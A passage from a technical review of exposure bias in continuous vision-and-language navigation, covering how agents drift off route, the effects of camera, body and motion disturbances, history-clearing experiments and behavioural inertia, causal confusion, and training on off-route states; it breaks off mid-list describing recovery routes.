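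Once the desk is out of frame, the policy can only match the words "wooden desk" to something else in view. If a wooden table in a side room looks similar enough, the agent turns left towards it. Krantz and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which their agent headed for the wrong windows, never passed the kitchen mentioned in the instruction, and stopped at the nearest couch. In other episodes, it failed because the object named in the instruction never came into view.

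Much stronger models still make such mistakes. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on continuous navigation without training it for the task. One instruction ended in a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas, next to the entrance to a dining room. In one run, the model reported that it had arrived when its camera showed a fireplace and pale seating, but it was 14.5 metres from the goal. It completed the same task in two other runs. Across three runs of 100 episodes each, 16 to 21 episodes failed per run. In all but one to three of each run's failures, the agent never came within the success distance of the goal. The model had no training on the benchmark's expert routes, so these failures are evidence that a plausible but wrong match between the view and the instruction can cause an episode to fail without exposure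 bias.

Some instructions also make wrong matches more likely. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, used vision-language models to score how clearly an instruction specifies the direction of travel. Failed episodes averaged 51.7 and successful ones 77.3. This correlation doesn't show that ambiguity caused the failures, since harder routes may simply be harder to describe.

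One way an episode can end after a wrong match is with the agent stuck against a wall. In a hall 2 metres wide, an agent that starts on the centre line with a 15-degree heading error touches the wall after about 3.5 metres. In R2R-CE the agent slides along the wall, but in RxR-CE it stops, so its next image is the same as the last. If the policy outputs another forward move, the agent can stay there for the rest of the episode.

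Agents also turn in circles. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that NaVid, a 7-billion-parameter policy that takes video of the episode so far as input, often rotated for more than 25 steps near the goal before it stopped. The main text gives the frequency as 70 per cent of episodes, but the appendix gives it as 70 per cent of failures, so the true frequency is uncertain.

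### Distance from the route and unfamiliar states

Distance from the route is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a state is. In the example, the agent's view became unusual before it had moved at all. Later it might stand a metre inside the wrong room, still within a 2-metre walk of the route, and see nothing that the instruction mentions. By contrast, an agent that has drifted 2 metres across a large living room may still see the same sofa and exit as the expert.

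Distance from the reference path is also an unreliable sign that the agent has gone wrong. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) trains a monitor to detect when a navigation agent is lost. The paper notes that a valid alternative route can leave the reference path, while a wrong target can be close to it, so it labels an agent as lost only when the agent's behaviour verifiably conflicts with the instruction. This fits the aim of the task better than a distance threshold, but someone has to decide what counts as a conflict.

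*From Routes to Steps* (2026) constructs off-route histories without reference to a distance threshold. It inserts four kinds of error into a correct path:

- a heading error of 30, 45, 60 or 90 degrees;
- a sideways detour, in which the agent turns 45 degrees and moves forward 0.25 to 0.75 metres;
- a half turn followed by 0.25 to 0.75 metres of backtracking;
- a local zigzag loop of 11 or 13 actions.

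The longest detour takes the agent 0.53 metres to the side, about as far as the single wrong turn does in 2 metres. These errors can all stay within a 2-metre threshold, yet each gives the policy a history that a shortest-path expert would not produce. The same part of the instruction applies throughout, so a policy that moves on to the next part has treated the detour as progress. The history still matters after the agent has returned, since *MOON* finds that retained images can hinder recovery.

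### What the graph of fixed viewpoints hid

Most of these failures were impossible in the original R2R task. Each building was a graph of about 117 viewpoints. An agent typically chose a direction in a panoramic image, and the simulator moved it to the nearest neighbouring viewpoint in that direction. A heading that was off by 15 degrees would usually lead to the same viewpoint as the correct one, so the move erased the error. The agent could not hit a wall or get stuck because the graph contained only walkable connections. Camera operators had framed every panorama carefully, and the agent always had its exact position and heading.

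A graph agent that chooses the wrong viewpoint still stands at another well-framed position. In the continuous simulator, an agent can end up anywhere on the floor, facing any of 24 headings measured relative to its starting direction, even with its camera against a cupboard.

Krantz and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2020 with an untrained agent that picks a random heading, takes 37 forward steps and stops. It succeeded in about 3 per cent of val-unseen episodes in the continuous simulator, whereas a similar agent on the graph had succeeded in 16.3 per cent. They call the two figures "not directly comparable", and the continuous benchmark leaves out the routes that were not walkable. The gap is a sign of how much the graph helped any agent to end up somewhere sensible, but it does not measure exposure bias, because neither agent had a trained policy.

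Krantz and colleagues also converted the paths of their best continuous agent into graph paths and submitted them to the original benchmark. The agent scored 0.21 on SPL in the test buildings, compared with 0.38 for a graph agent with a similar architecture. The comparison puts the continuous agent at a disadvantage because it could not succeed on the unwalkable routes and its paths sometimes crossed areas with few viewpoints. They estimate that these effects lowered its score by about 0.10, which would still leave a gap of about 0.07.

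*From Routes to Steps* found that 99 of the 3,669 val-unseen episodes in RxR-CE, a continuous benchmark, have a start and a goal on disconnected parts of the walkable surface, so every agent fails these episodes whether or not it drifts.

### Shifts from outside and shifts that the policy causes

On a real robot, wheels slip, legs sway and the camera may sit lower than it did in training. Two functions help to separate these causes from the policy's own errors:

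$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t, c)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state, $a_t$ the action the policy chooses, $w_t$ any disturbance while the robot carries out that action, and $c$ the camera's placement. If $w_t$ and $c$ are the same as in training, only the policy's choice of actions can take the agent away from the expert's states. Such a departure is exposure bias in the strict sense. Sliding along a wall counts as exposure bias in this sense, because in R2R-CE it is part of $f$ in both training and testing, and the agent slides only after it has steered into the wall.

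A lower camera changes the image even when the agent is exactly on the expert's route. The first error then comes from ordinary distribution shift, but it takes the agent into new states, where the policy's own drift begins. A drop in success under an imposed disturbance therefore combines both effects. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) comes closer to testing drift alone by forcing an agent to begin with its least probable actions while leaving the camera and the execution of movements unchanged.

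### Inaccurate movement

Small execution errors add up to a large displacement if nothing corrects them. *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026) added noise to the movements of an agent that receives a floor plan along with its instruction. The drift accumulated over the route, but the success rate stayed relatively stable, and the lowest level of noise improved performance slightly. The agent evidently corrected much of the drift. The floor plan may have helped, so the result might not hold for agents without one.

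In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) found much larger effects. The robot had to follow a person described in a short text, so the goal moved and there was no route to remember. They tested three policies on 2,102 episodes and disturbed the robot's body after each commanded step, with the camera recording the true motion. A "current" pushed the robot in one constant direction, a "veer" rotated it the same way at every forward step, and a "gust" pushed it in varying directions that averaged out to zero. At the highest level, each disturbance was 48 per cent of a normal step, or about 9 centimetres for pushes and 4.3 degrees for rotations. Two further disturbances turned the robot until the person was out of view, either between one image and the next or over several images.

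| Share of undisturbed success lost at the highest level, % | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 66 | 47 | 59 |
| Veer | 54 | 7 | 80 |
| Gust | 36 | 19 | 33 |
| Sudden loss of view | 81 | 91 | 95 |
| Gradual loss of view | 69 | 44 | 90 |

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that persistence does more harm than the size of the displacement. A simple calculation supports this. A constant, uncorrected push of 9 centimetres per step moves the robot 5 metres off course over 56 steps. Independent pushes of that size to the left or right would typically leave it only about 0.7 metres away. The gusts in the experiment were correlated over time, so they fall between these two cases. An uncorrected heading error also persists, so a single wrong turn can matter more than many small wobbles.

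After a sudden loss of view, which resembles a landmark leaving the frame, the policies turned back towards the person barely more often than chance. To find out why, Zlotnikov and colleagues examined the networks' internal states. They could read the direction of a large rotation from these states. They then rendered the same event with the rotation reversed and copied internal states from one version into the other. The part of the state that carried the direction accounted for only a few per cent of the difference in how the agent turned.

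A scripted controller that was given the direction of the rotation and used only the robot's normal actions found the person again more often than the policy did, for every policy and dataset. It recovered most of the lost success for LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA, and about half for Uni-NaVid. Much of the failure therefore came from what the policy did after the rotation, even though the rotation itself was an external disturbance.

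### A different body or camera

Wang, Xia and colleagues measured how a physical body affects navigation by rebuilding the R2R-CE buildings in VLN-PE, a simulator with realistic physics. Their robots can fall over or get stuck, which the researchers define as moving less than 0.2 metres and turning less than 15 degrees in 50 steps. The success rates of three policies trained in the Habitat simulator fell by 10, 16 and 18 percentage points when a walking humanoid carried out their actions.

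The table gives val-unseen success rates for one of the three, an updated version of Krantz and colleagues' attention-based agent. In the first row, the humanoid teleports to each commanded position, which removes the physics of walking.

| Body | Trained in Habitat, % | Trained on data from that body, % |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid without walking physics | 21.7 | – |
| Humanoid, walking | 16.0 | 18.8 |
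| Wheeled robot | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Quadruped, camera at about 0.5 m | 4.7 | 17.0 |

Walking lowered the Habitat-trained policy's score by 5.7 points. The policy failed almost completely on the quadruped. The robot's low camera probably explains most of that failure, since the policy did about as well on the quadruped as on the humanoid once it had trained on each robot's own data. The comparison is imperfect because the two robots also move differently.

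In another experiment the researchers kept the instructions and buildings the same and changed only how they collected the training data. A policy trained on data without walking succeeded in 21.3 per cent of episodes when it didn't have to walk. When it did, it succeeded in 13.5 per cent and the humanoid fell in 25.7 per cent. Training on data recorded during walking raised success to 18.8 per cent and reduced falls to 18.6 per cent. The gain therefore came from training on the motion and images that a walking body produces.

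Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, varied only the camera's height and tilt. For each episode they drew a height within 0.5 metres of the standard one and a tilt of up to 30 degrees up or down. They tested ETPNav, an agent that sees in all directions and picks waypoints from a map it builds as it moves. Its success rate on the val-unseen split fell from 56.7 to 46.8 per cent on R2R-CE, and from 53.8 to 39 per cent on RxR-CE. A landmark cannot leave this agent's view to the left or right, so seeing familiar objects from a different angle is enough to cause errors.

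ETPNav's success rate varied widely with camera placement, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points across 81 fixed placements. It succeeded in 54.2 per cent of episodes with the camera placement of one commercial robot, the LoCoBot, and in 23.1 per cent with that of another, the Stretch RE-1. Retraining on varied camera placements by itself raised success under varied views only slightly, from 46.8 to 49.8 per cent. Sun and colleagues reached 54.6 per cent by also training the network to produce similar internal features and waypoints for the standard and shifted views of the same place.

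Disturbances that change from one image to the next can do more damage. Wang, Fang and colleagues report that lighting changes and fluctuating camera height typically reduced performance by around 10 per cent. Motion blur cut the success rate of StreamVLN from 57.0 to 35.3 per cent, and an oscillating viewpoint cut it to 20.1 per cent. Motion blur also reduced the SPL of another policy, JanusVLN, from 56.8 to 4.2. The researchers class motion blur and viewpoint oscillation as severe, so these figures show what can go wrong on a shaking robot rather than the average loss in ordinary use.

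The effect of lighting depends on the policy and on how dark the building is. In VLN-PE, dim light reduced NaVid's success rate from 22.4 to 10.0 per cent but changed the success rates of two smaller policies by less than 2 percentage points. Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to depth images, which the smaller policies receive and NaVid does not. However, the smaller policies had also trained in VLN-PE and NaVid had not, which may explain part of the difference.

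### Where the first error falls

*NavQ* (Xu, Gong and Mu, 2025) compares where two agents first leave the expert's path on REVERIE, a benchmark in which agents move between fixed viewpoints and the instruction describes a target object without giving a route. The expert typically needs four to seven moves. The first agent, DUET, is an established graph-based agent. The second, also called NavQ, adds to DUET a prediction of what lies beyond each possible next viewpoint.

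NavQ reproduced the expert's path exactly in 580 of 3,521 val-unseen episodes, and DUET did so in 468. In the remaining episodes, NavQ made fewer first errors than DUET at the beginning and in the middle of the route. Xu and colleagues see this as support for their design, since a prediction helps most early on, when the agent has seen little of the building.

Agents often reached the goal even after leaving the expert's path. NavQ succeeded in 53.2 per cent of episodes but copied the expert exactly in only 16 per cent, so more than two-thirds of its successes included at least one departure. Some of these departures were probably sensible exploration, since the instruction named no route. Both agents could also return to any viewpoint they had seen but not visited, which makes recovery easier than in a continuous environment.

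Raw counts of first errors make early decisions look harder than they are. Suppose an agent has a constant 30 per cent chance of leaving the expert's path at each of five decisions. It follows the whole path in 17 per cent of runs, close to NavQ's figure. Its first error falls on the first decision in 30 per cent of runs, on the second in 21 per cent, and on the fifth in only 7 per cent, although all five decisions are equally hard. Finding the hard decisions requires dividing the number of first errors at each decision by the number of runs that reached it while still on the expert's path.

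In a continuous building, almost no run matches the expert's path exactly, so researchers would have to use the deviation onset instead. But the onset can come long after the mistake that caused it. In the open hall, the wrong turn counted as a deviation only after 31 forward steps, and the image that led to the mistake may have been far back in the policy's history by then.

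## Testing whether drift causes the failures

An agent that leaves the route and then fails may have failed for another reason. For example, a policy that mistakes a wooden table for the desk in its instruction will go to the wrong room even if it has trained on every spot along the way. To attribute the failure to exposure bias, one has to show that the same policy does better when its states and history resemble the expert's. A simulator makes this test possible because it can restore any moment of a rollout and run it again with one thing changed.

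### Comparing accuracy on two sets of states

The first step is to measure the two error rates from the theory, $e$ on held-out expert routes and $e'$ on the states that the policy visits. For $e'$, the policy controls the agent throughout, and the shortest-path planner only labels each pose the agent reaches with the next action on the shortest path.

Measuring $e$ in both familiar and unfamiliar buildings separates the effect of drift from that of new surroundings. For example, a policy might agree with the expert on 92 per cent of steps on held-out routes in the training buildings, 86 per cent on expert routes in new buildings, and 70 per cent in its own rollouts in the new buildings. The new surroundings would then account for 6 points of the drop, and drift may account for the other 16.

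Exposure bias may also account for fewer of the failures than a drop in off-route accuracy suggests. Some off-route states are hard for any policy, since a camera pressed against a cupboard shows very little. Agreement with the planner is also a crude measure of accuracy, because many disagreements are harmless. Recording how many metres each action adds to the remaining walk measures the damage better. If accuracy is about equal on and off the route at the same stage, exposure bias is a poor explanation for the failures.

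### Recording when the agent leaves the route

The next step is to log each deviation onset, using a threshold such as *MOON*'s 2 metres from the reference route. The log should include the pose, the history and the number of steps left, so that the run can be restarted from that point. It should also record when the agent was last close to the route, say within half a metre, because the mistake usually comes before the onset.

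*MOON* applied this criterion to 600 randomly chosen val-unseen episodes of R2R-CE. Each of the four policies (NaVIDA, StreamVLN, NaVILA and Uni-NaVid) ran every episode with its weights frozen, giving 2,400 rollouts. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and success rates.

| Rollout | Number | Share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed within 2 m of the route and succeeded | 1,113 | 46.4% |
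| Stayed within 2 m of the route and failed | 352 | 14.7% |
| Left the route and succeeded | 125 | 5.2% |
| Left the route and failed | 790 | 32.9% |
| Left the route only after the last decision | 20 | 0.8% |

In about three in ten failures, the agent never strayed more than 2 metres from the route. These agents must have stopped in the wrong place, got stuck or run out of steps. Large drift did not contribute to these failures, though a small drift or a wrong heading may have.

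The table also gives a rough upper bound on how much large departures from the route reduce success. Rollouts that stayed near the route succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time. If those that left it had succeeded as often, overall success would have been about 24 percentage points higher. The true effect is probably smaller, since agents probably stray more often on difficult routes.

The 2-metre threshold also counts harmless detours as drift, and these probably explain some of the 125 rollouts that left the route and still succeeded. *MOON* uses a stricter criterion, labelling an agent as lost only if it is more than 2 metres from the route now and at half or more of a set of check points over the next 15 steps. In rollouts on the R2R-CE training routes, 64.5 per cent of the off-route steps that did not meet this criterion belonged to successful episodes, compared with less than 18 per cent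 of those that did. Conclusions that hold only at 2 metres are doubtful, so a careful study would repeat its analysis with several thresholds and with the stricter criterion.

### Restarting with one thing changed

Logs and accuracy figures are still only correlations. A causal test restarts the policy from a logged state and changes one thing.

| Change | What stays the same | Result that supports exposure bias | Result that counts against it |
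|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or replace the history at the onset | Pose, image, instruction | Success rises | Success does not change |
| Move the agent back to the route, facing along it | History, instruction, building | Success rises | Success does not change |
| Move it back and also give it the expert's history | Instruction, building | Most runs now succeed | Most runs still fail |
| Force a wrong action in randomly chosen episodes | Instruction, building | Success falls sharply | The agent usually recovers |

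The third test is the most informative about how much drift hurts performance, because it estimates how the same episodes would have gone without drift. If most runs still fail when the agent is given the expert's position and history, the agent would probably have failed without drift too.

Agents that go wrong by themselves tend to do so in difficult places, but researchers can break the link between errors and difficulty by forcing the error in randomly chosen episodes. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) shows one forced error on a graph of viewpoints. The researchers pushed the agent to a wrong viewpoint while it was carrying out "walk straight following cabinet". It saw no cabinet there and went back to a viewpoint that matched the instruction. The method then deleted the detour from the agent's recorded path, so later decisions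 used a history without the mistake. A single hand-picked example can't give a recovery rate, but applying the same push to a few hundred random episodes would.

Every restart must give the policy the same number of remaining steps and the same memory, apart from the part under test. StreamVLN's memory includes internal computations from its recent steps, so *MOON* rebuilt a full history by replaying the recorded images and inserting the recorded answers one by one. If the simulator is deterministic and the policy always takes its most probable action, an unchanged restart should reproduce the original run, which makes it an easy check of the procedure.

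### Ruling out other causes

Two runs restarted from the same state share the same building and instruction, so neither the building nor the instruction can explain a difference between the runs. Either could still explain why the agent first left the route.

Repeating the measurements on held-out routes in the training buildings tests whether unfamiliar buildings cause the failures. If the agent leaves the route about as often in the training buildings as in unfamiliar ones, new surroundings are not the main cause.

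Researchers can check for ambiguous instructions by asking people to follow the instructions from the failed episodes, or by rewriting them so that each turn names a visible landmark and running the policy again. This check is worthwhile because Wang, Fang and colleagues found that failed episodes had less clear instructions. If the agent keeps to the route once the wording is clear, its original failure began with the unclear wording, before any drift.

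Stopping errors are the easiest to count. *NaVIDA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists published R2R-CE results for all four policies. Oracle success, which ignores where the agent stops, is 6.3 to 8.5 percentage points higher than success. So in 12 to 21 per cent of each policy's failed episodes, the agent reached the goal area but did not end there.

Some of these stopping errors may come from exposure bias, since the policy learned to stop at the end of expert histories. One can test this by steering the agent along the expert's route to the goal and checking whether the policy then stops. If it does not, drift is not the cause of the error. If it stops there but fails to stop after reaching the same spot on its own, the cause is its history or its exact pose.

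### What happens when the history is cleared

*MOON* carried out the first test in the table of restarts. It ran the policy twice from each deviation onset, once with its full visual history and once with only the instruction and the current image. It did the same halfway through each rollout that never left the route, and at a point in each deviation at least ten steps after the onset.

| Starting state | Number of states | Success with full history, % | Success with history cleared, % |
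|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 1,465 | 76.0 | 48.3 |
| Deviation onset | 915 | 13.7 | 28.6 |
| Ten or more steps after onset | 779 | 13.1 | 26.3 |

Clearing the history at the onset doubled success, a gain of 15 points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.8 to 18.1). Clearing it while the agent was on the route removed more than a third of the successes. Both effects appeared in all four policies, although they store their histories differently. NaVIDA and NaVILA keep seven or eight images spread over the whole episode, StreamVLN keeps its last 32 steps in detail and older ones in summary, and Uni-NaVid merges similar images and keeps less detail for older ones.

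Clearing the history led to success in 195 of the 790 onset states where the agent had failed with its full history, but led to failure in 58 of the 125 where it had succeeded. The net gain is 137 successes, or 5.7 percentage points over all 2,400 rollouts. When *MOON* repeated the test on a fifth policy, clearing the history at the first step beyond 2 metres raised success on the whole val-unseen set by 5.2 points. Both gains are far below the 24-point ceiling, so the retained history explains only part of the drop in success that leaving the route may cause.

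The pattern in the table could arise even if history had no special role. Almost all the onset states lead to failure, so any random change to the policy's behaviour might rescue more runs than it spoils. On the route, where most runs succeed, the same change would do net harm. The experiments that changed the history without removing it are evidence against this explanation, because they disturbed the policy's input just as thoroughly and barely improved recovery.

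### Why misleading images are not the main cause

*MOON* tested whether the harm comes from pictures of the wrong room accumulating in the agent's history. At the 779 later states, it deleted every image recorded after the onset and kept the rest. This raised success from 13.1 to 16.3 per cent, about a quarter of the gain from clearing everything, which raised success to 26.3 per cent.

For the other substitutions at these states, each figure is the number of percentage points by which the success rate was lower than with clearing.

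| History the policy received | Shortfall against clearing |
|---|---|
| Full history | 13.2 |
| Full history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| History of the same length from another building | 12.5 |
| History up to the deviation onset | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current image, same length | 8.7 |
| Visual noise, same length | 7.7 |
| History up to 0.5 m from the route | 7.4 |
| The two most recent steps only | 3.5 |

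After a deviation, a history from a different building did almost as much harm as the agent's own, and noise did more than half as much. While the agent was on the route, the content clearly mattered. Shuffling the history lowered success by 5 to 11 points and swapping it lowered success by 6 to 20, depending on the policy. *MOON* concludes that after a deviation, the presence and length of the history matter more than what it depicts.

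This conclusion holds better for some policies than for others. Cutting the history at 0.5 metres reduced StreamVLN's shortfall only from 16.2 to 14.8 points, but it reduced NaVILA's from 8.0 to 0.6. The NaVILA result is very uncertain because it comes from 163 states, but images from beyond half a metre could well explain most of its smaller shortfall. Cutting the history also shortens it, so this test does not fully separate the two explanations. As the missed desk example showed, an agent can have an unusual view before it moves, so a history that stays close to the route may still contain misleading images.

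Cutting the history also creates a jump between its last image and the current one, which could itself cause harm. To test this, *MOON* created similar gaps on the route by leaving out the last 10 or 20 steps. Every policy still succeeded more often with these histories than with a cleared one, by between 9 and 27 points. A gap alone is therefore unlikely to explain the harm.

*MOON* also tried replacing the agent's history with the expert's. On the 420 states where this was possible, the policy received only the images that the expert would have seen along the route. Its success was still lower than with clearing the history, by 9.7 points for NaVIDA, 8.0 for StreamVLN and 7.5 for Uni-NaVid, though the StreamVLN figure is compatible with no effect. So even the expert's history can reduce success when the agent is off the route. Shortest-path training routes pair long histories only with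 on-route states, and the policy may have learned to act on the history as if the agent were always on the route.

### Behavioural inertia

After a deviation, the agents with a full history mostly carry on without turning. *MOON* calls this behavioural inertia. To measure it, the study looked at moments just after a forward step and recorded whether the policy's next group of actions contained a turn. It then generated the same number of actions from a shortest-path expert at the same pose.

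| Share that continued without turning, % | Expert | Policies with full history | Policies with history cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 31.0 | 49.5 | 20.4 |
| Deviation onset | 1.9 | 48.1 | 10.9 |
| Ten or more steps after onset | 4.8 | 46.8 | 9.3 |

At the onset, the expert nearly always turns because it has to lead the agent back from the wrong direction. With a full history, the policies continued about as often as they did on the route, which suggests that they hardly respond to the change in their situation. Clearing the history made them turn far more often. They also turned too often on the route, where they continued in 20.4 per cent of cases compared with the expert's 31.0, which may partly explain why clearing does harm there.

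The measure counts a decision to stop as continuing, but excluding stops lowers the figure only from 48.1 to 44.9 per cent. More seriously, the measure ignores which way the agent turns. At the onset, the cleared policies turned in about 90 per cent of these cases, yet clearing brought success to only 28.6 per cent. Recovery usually requires a turn, but an agent can turn and still walk into another wrong room.

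Clearing the history encourages turning, perhaps partly because it leaves the policy with the same kind of input it gets at the start of an episode, an instruction and a single view. Every training route begins this way, and the agent often has to turn at the start to face its first landmark. Clearing would then help by giving the policy a familiar kind of history, even though the agent's position is still unfamiliar.

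### Causal confusion and copycat policies

Researchers had found similar behaviour in other imitation-learned policies years earlier. The general problem, causal confusion, occurs when a policy treats something that accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking in the training data almost perfectly from the light, so training does little to make it respond to pedestrians. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

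Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this mistake because the light and braking occur together there too. An experimenter would have to switch the light on by hand and see whether the expert brakes. Clearing or replacing a navigation agent's history is the same kind of intervention, but it tests the trained policy instead of the expert.

Extra information makes the policy worse in the driving example, and de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving study that found the same result in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance between problems and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). De Haan and colleagues deliberately reproduced the effect in several simple control tasks and Atari games by showing policies their previous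 action. In Pong, this lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also the score in play.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common version of this problem, in which the misleading clue is the expert's previous action. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, the recording shows many braking actions in a row, followed by many accelerating actions. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts all of these correctly except the first acceleration, when the light turns green, but if it controlled the car itself, it would keep braking and never drive off.

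Wen and colleagues propose that such copycat policies arise when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its history. Navigation meets both conditions. On a route with 20 forward steps, 6 left turns, 18 more forward steps and a stop, repeating the previous action is right for 41 of the 44 actions after the first, or 93 per cent. The three errors are at the start of the turn, the end of the turn and the stop, which are the only decisions that matter on this route. Krantz and colleagues put extra weight on steps where the action changes, which increases the penalty for copying. With their factor of 3.2, the three errors make up 19 per cent of the total weight instead of 7 per cent.

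The second condition also holds by design in some navigation policies. StreamVLN keeps its recent actions in memory alongside the images. Zhu and colleagues train NaVIDA on about 2.4 million examples to infer which actions led from one image to another, to teach it how actions change the view. This training could make copying easier, although NaVIDA was one of the two policies that continued least often after a deviation. *Efficient-VLN* (2025) packs many steps of a route into one training sequence and masks the earlier actions to prevent what it calls "action leakage".

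Wen and colleagues also offer a diagnostic that takes little compute. They trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone, first on the expert's runs and then on the imitator's. In all six of their simulated control tasks, the imitator was more predictable than the expert. On the Hopper task, the prediction error was eight times smaller for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Anyone with navigation rollouts can run the same test without further simulation. For policies that output several actions at once, the test should predict only the first action of each group, since the policy chose the rest at the same time. It also makes sense to exclude agents stuck against walls, which repeat their actions for a different reason.

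*MOON* presents behavioural inertia as related to these failures, but the details differ. The policies still continued in 45.5 per cent of onset cases when their histories were swapped for ones from another building. If they were simply repeating the last action in the history, the swap should have changed their behaviour considerably. The study's hypothesis is that a long history has itself become a cue to continue. The effect of swapping also varied between policies. It lowered NaVIDA's continuation rate from 35.0 to 24.4 per cent and raised Uni-NaVid's from 52.1 to 61.9 per cent, so the history's content has some influence, but not a consistent one.

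The history helps so much on the route that removing it from training is unattractive. Wen and colleagues instead train the policy to discard only the information about the previous action that does not help predict the next one. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action, while the policy learns features that make this prediction fail. The method needs no further access to the expert, and it improved performance in their control tasks.

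### Problems with the inference

The same agent in the same place did better without its history, and that comparison is sound. Comparing on-route with off-route states is less reliable because they come from different episodes. The on-route states all come from rollouts that never deviated, which were probably easier. History may be harmful in difficult episodes generally, even before the agent leaves the route. Clearing the history ten or twenty steps before the deviation began, in the episodes where the agent did deviate, would settle this. If clearing it already helped at that point, the deviation would not be what turns history from helpful to harmful.

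The intervention also tests only part of exposure bias. An agent off the route has both an unfamiliar history and an unfamiliar position, and every condition in *MOON* leaves the agent where it is. Both runs fail from 595 of the onset states (65.0 per cent). These cases may include agents whose position is too unfamiliar, instructions that make no sense from where the agent stands, and routes that the policy could not have followed anyway. Moving the agent back to the route, as in the second and third tests in the table of restarts, would help to separate these cases.

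Repeated sampling gives some idea of how many of these failures are beyond the policy's abilities. *MOON* took 320 onset states, 80 for each policy, where the agent had failed with its full history. It then made eight attempts from each state, sampling each action from the policy's own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. At least one attempt succeeded in 30.3 per cent of states with the full history and in 61.6 per cent after the history was cleared. In many of these states the policy can therefore recover, but its most probable actions given the full history do not lead to recovery.

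Luck inflates both figures. An agent that picks random actions succeeds in about 3 per cent of R2R-CE episodes, and eight independent attempts at that rate would include at least one success 22 per cent of the time. Random actions from a deviation onset could succeed more or less often than that, but the 30.3 per cent may not be far above chance. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, because both had the same number of attempts from the same states. A deployed agent also gets only one attempt and cannot tell in advance which sample would succeed.

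At least two of these policies had seen off-route states in training. Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *StreamVLN*, collected 240,000 samples with DAgger, about a quarter of their navigation data, using a shortest-path planner as the expert. Zhu and colleagues also include DAgger data in NaVIDA's training. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) lists shortest-path demonstrations, videos of people touring buildings, and question-answering data, but no corrections from the policy's own rollouts.

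Uni-NaVid's case is unclear. *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 3.6 million navigation samples from four kinds of task, but *MOON* ran an interim version from Dexbotic instead of the official weights.

| Policy | Corrective data | Continued without turning at onset, full history, % | Gain from clearing at later states, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVIDA | Yes | 35.0 | 15.1 |
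| StreamVLN | Yes | 33.1 | 16.2 |
| NaVILA | None listed | 68.7 | 8.0 |
| Uni-NaVid | Unclear | 52.1 | 12.4 |

The two policies trained with corrective data continued less often after a deviation, but they also improved the most when their history was removed. Neither pattern is strong evidence about what corrective training does, because there are only four policies and they differ in size, memory and training data. The table does show that corrective training had not removed the problem. Because *MOON*'s pooled results include these two policies, they don't measure the effect of teacher forcing alone, and a policy trained only on expert routes might do worse.

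StreamVLN would allow a more direct comparison. Wei and colleagues trained it for one epoch on expert routes alone, then collected corrections for it and trained it for a second epoch on a mixture that included those corrections and general image and video data. Running the same restarts on the model before and after the second epoch would show how much of the inertia the additional training removes. To isolate the effect of the corrections, the comparison would have to hold the general image and video data constant.

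## Training on states the expert never visits

If an agent makes mistakes off the route because its training data cover only the route, the obvious remedy is to add data from off the route. Each new example pairs a state missing from the expert's own runs with the action the expert would take there. Researchers obtain these states either by deliberately pushing the expert off course before training any policy, or by letting a partly trained policy drive and recording where it goes.

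### Pushing the expert off course

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version (1988) learned from artificial road images. Later versions were trained on a few minutes of human driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so none of the recorded images showed how to return from its edge. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve, with learning switched off while the van left the middle of the lane and on while it returned, but this would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic. Instead, his software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, each showing roughly how the road would look from a slightly different position or heading. It labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the displaced van to the point ahead that the driver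 was steering towards.

Shifting an image works for small displacements on a flat road. Indoors, nearby furniture looks different from every angle, so the new view has to come from a simulator or from a robot that is actually in the new place. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) moves the robot to new places by adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands, and records the commands that the demonstrator intended. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues later analysed this approach. To choose the amount of noise, Laskey and colleagues train a policy on the demonstrations so far, measure how its actions differ from the demonstrator's on held-out examples, and add noise of about that size to the next demonstrations. In a grasping task on a physical robot, the method improved performance by 62 per cent on average over plain cloning.

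For an agent with four discrete actions, the natural equivalent is to replace the planner's action with a wrong one at about the policy's own error rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, a 56-step route would contain five or six wrong actions. The planner would correct most of them at the next step, so the agent would seldom be more than a turn or two off course.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, create larger deviations from a map. Their agent walks through streets, parks and buildings to a goal given as coordinates, without a written instruction. For each standard route computed by a planner, they generate a recovery route as follows:

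1. Choose a convergence point on the standard route, 5 metres ahead of the start.
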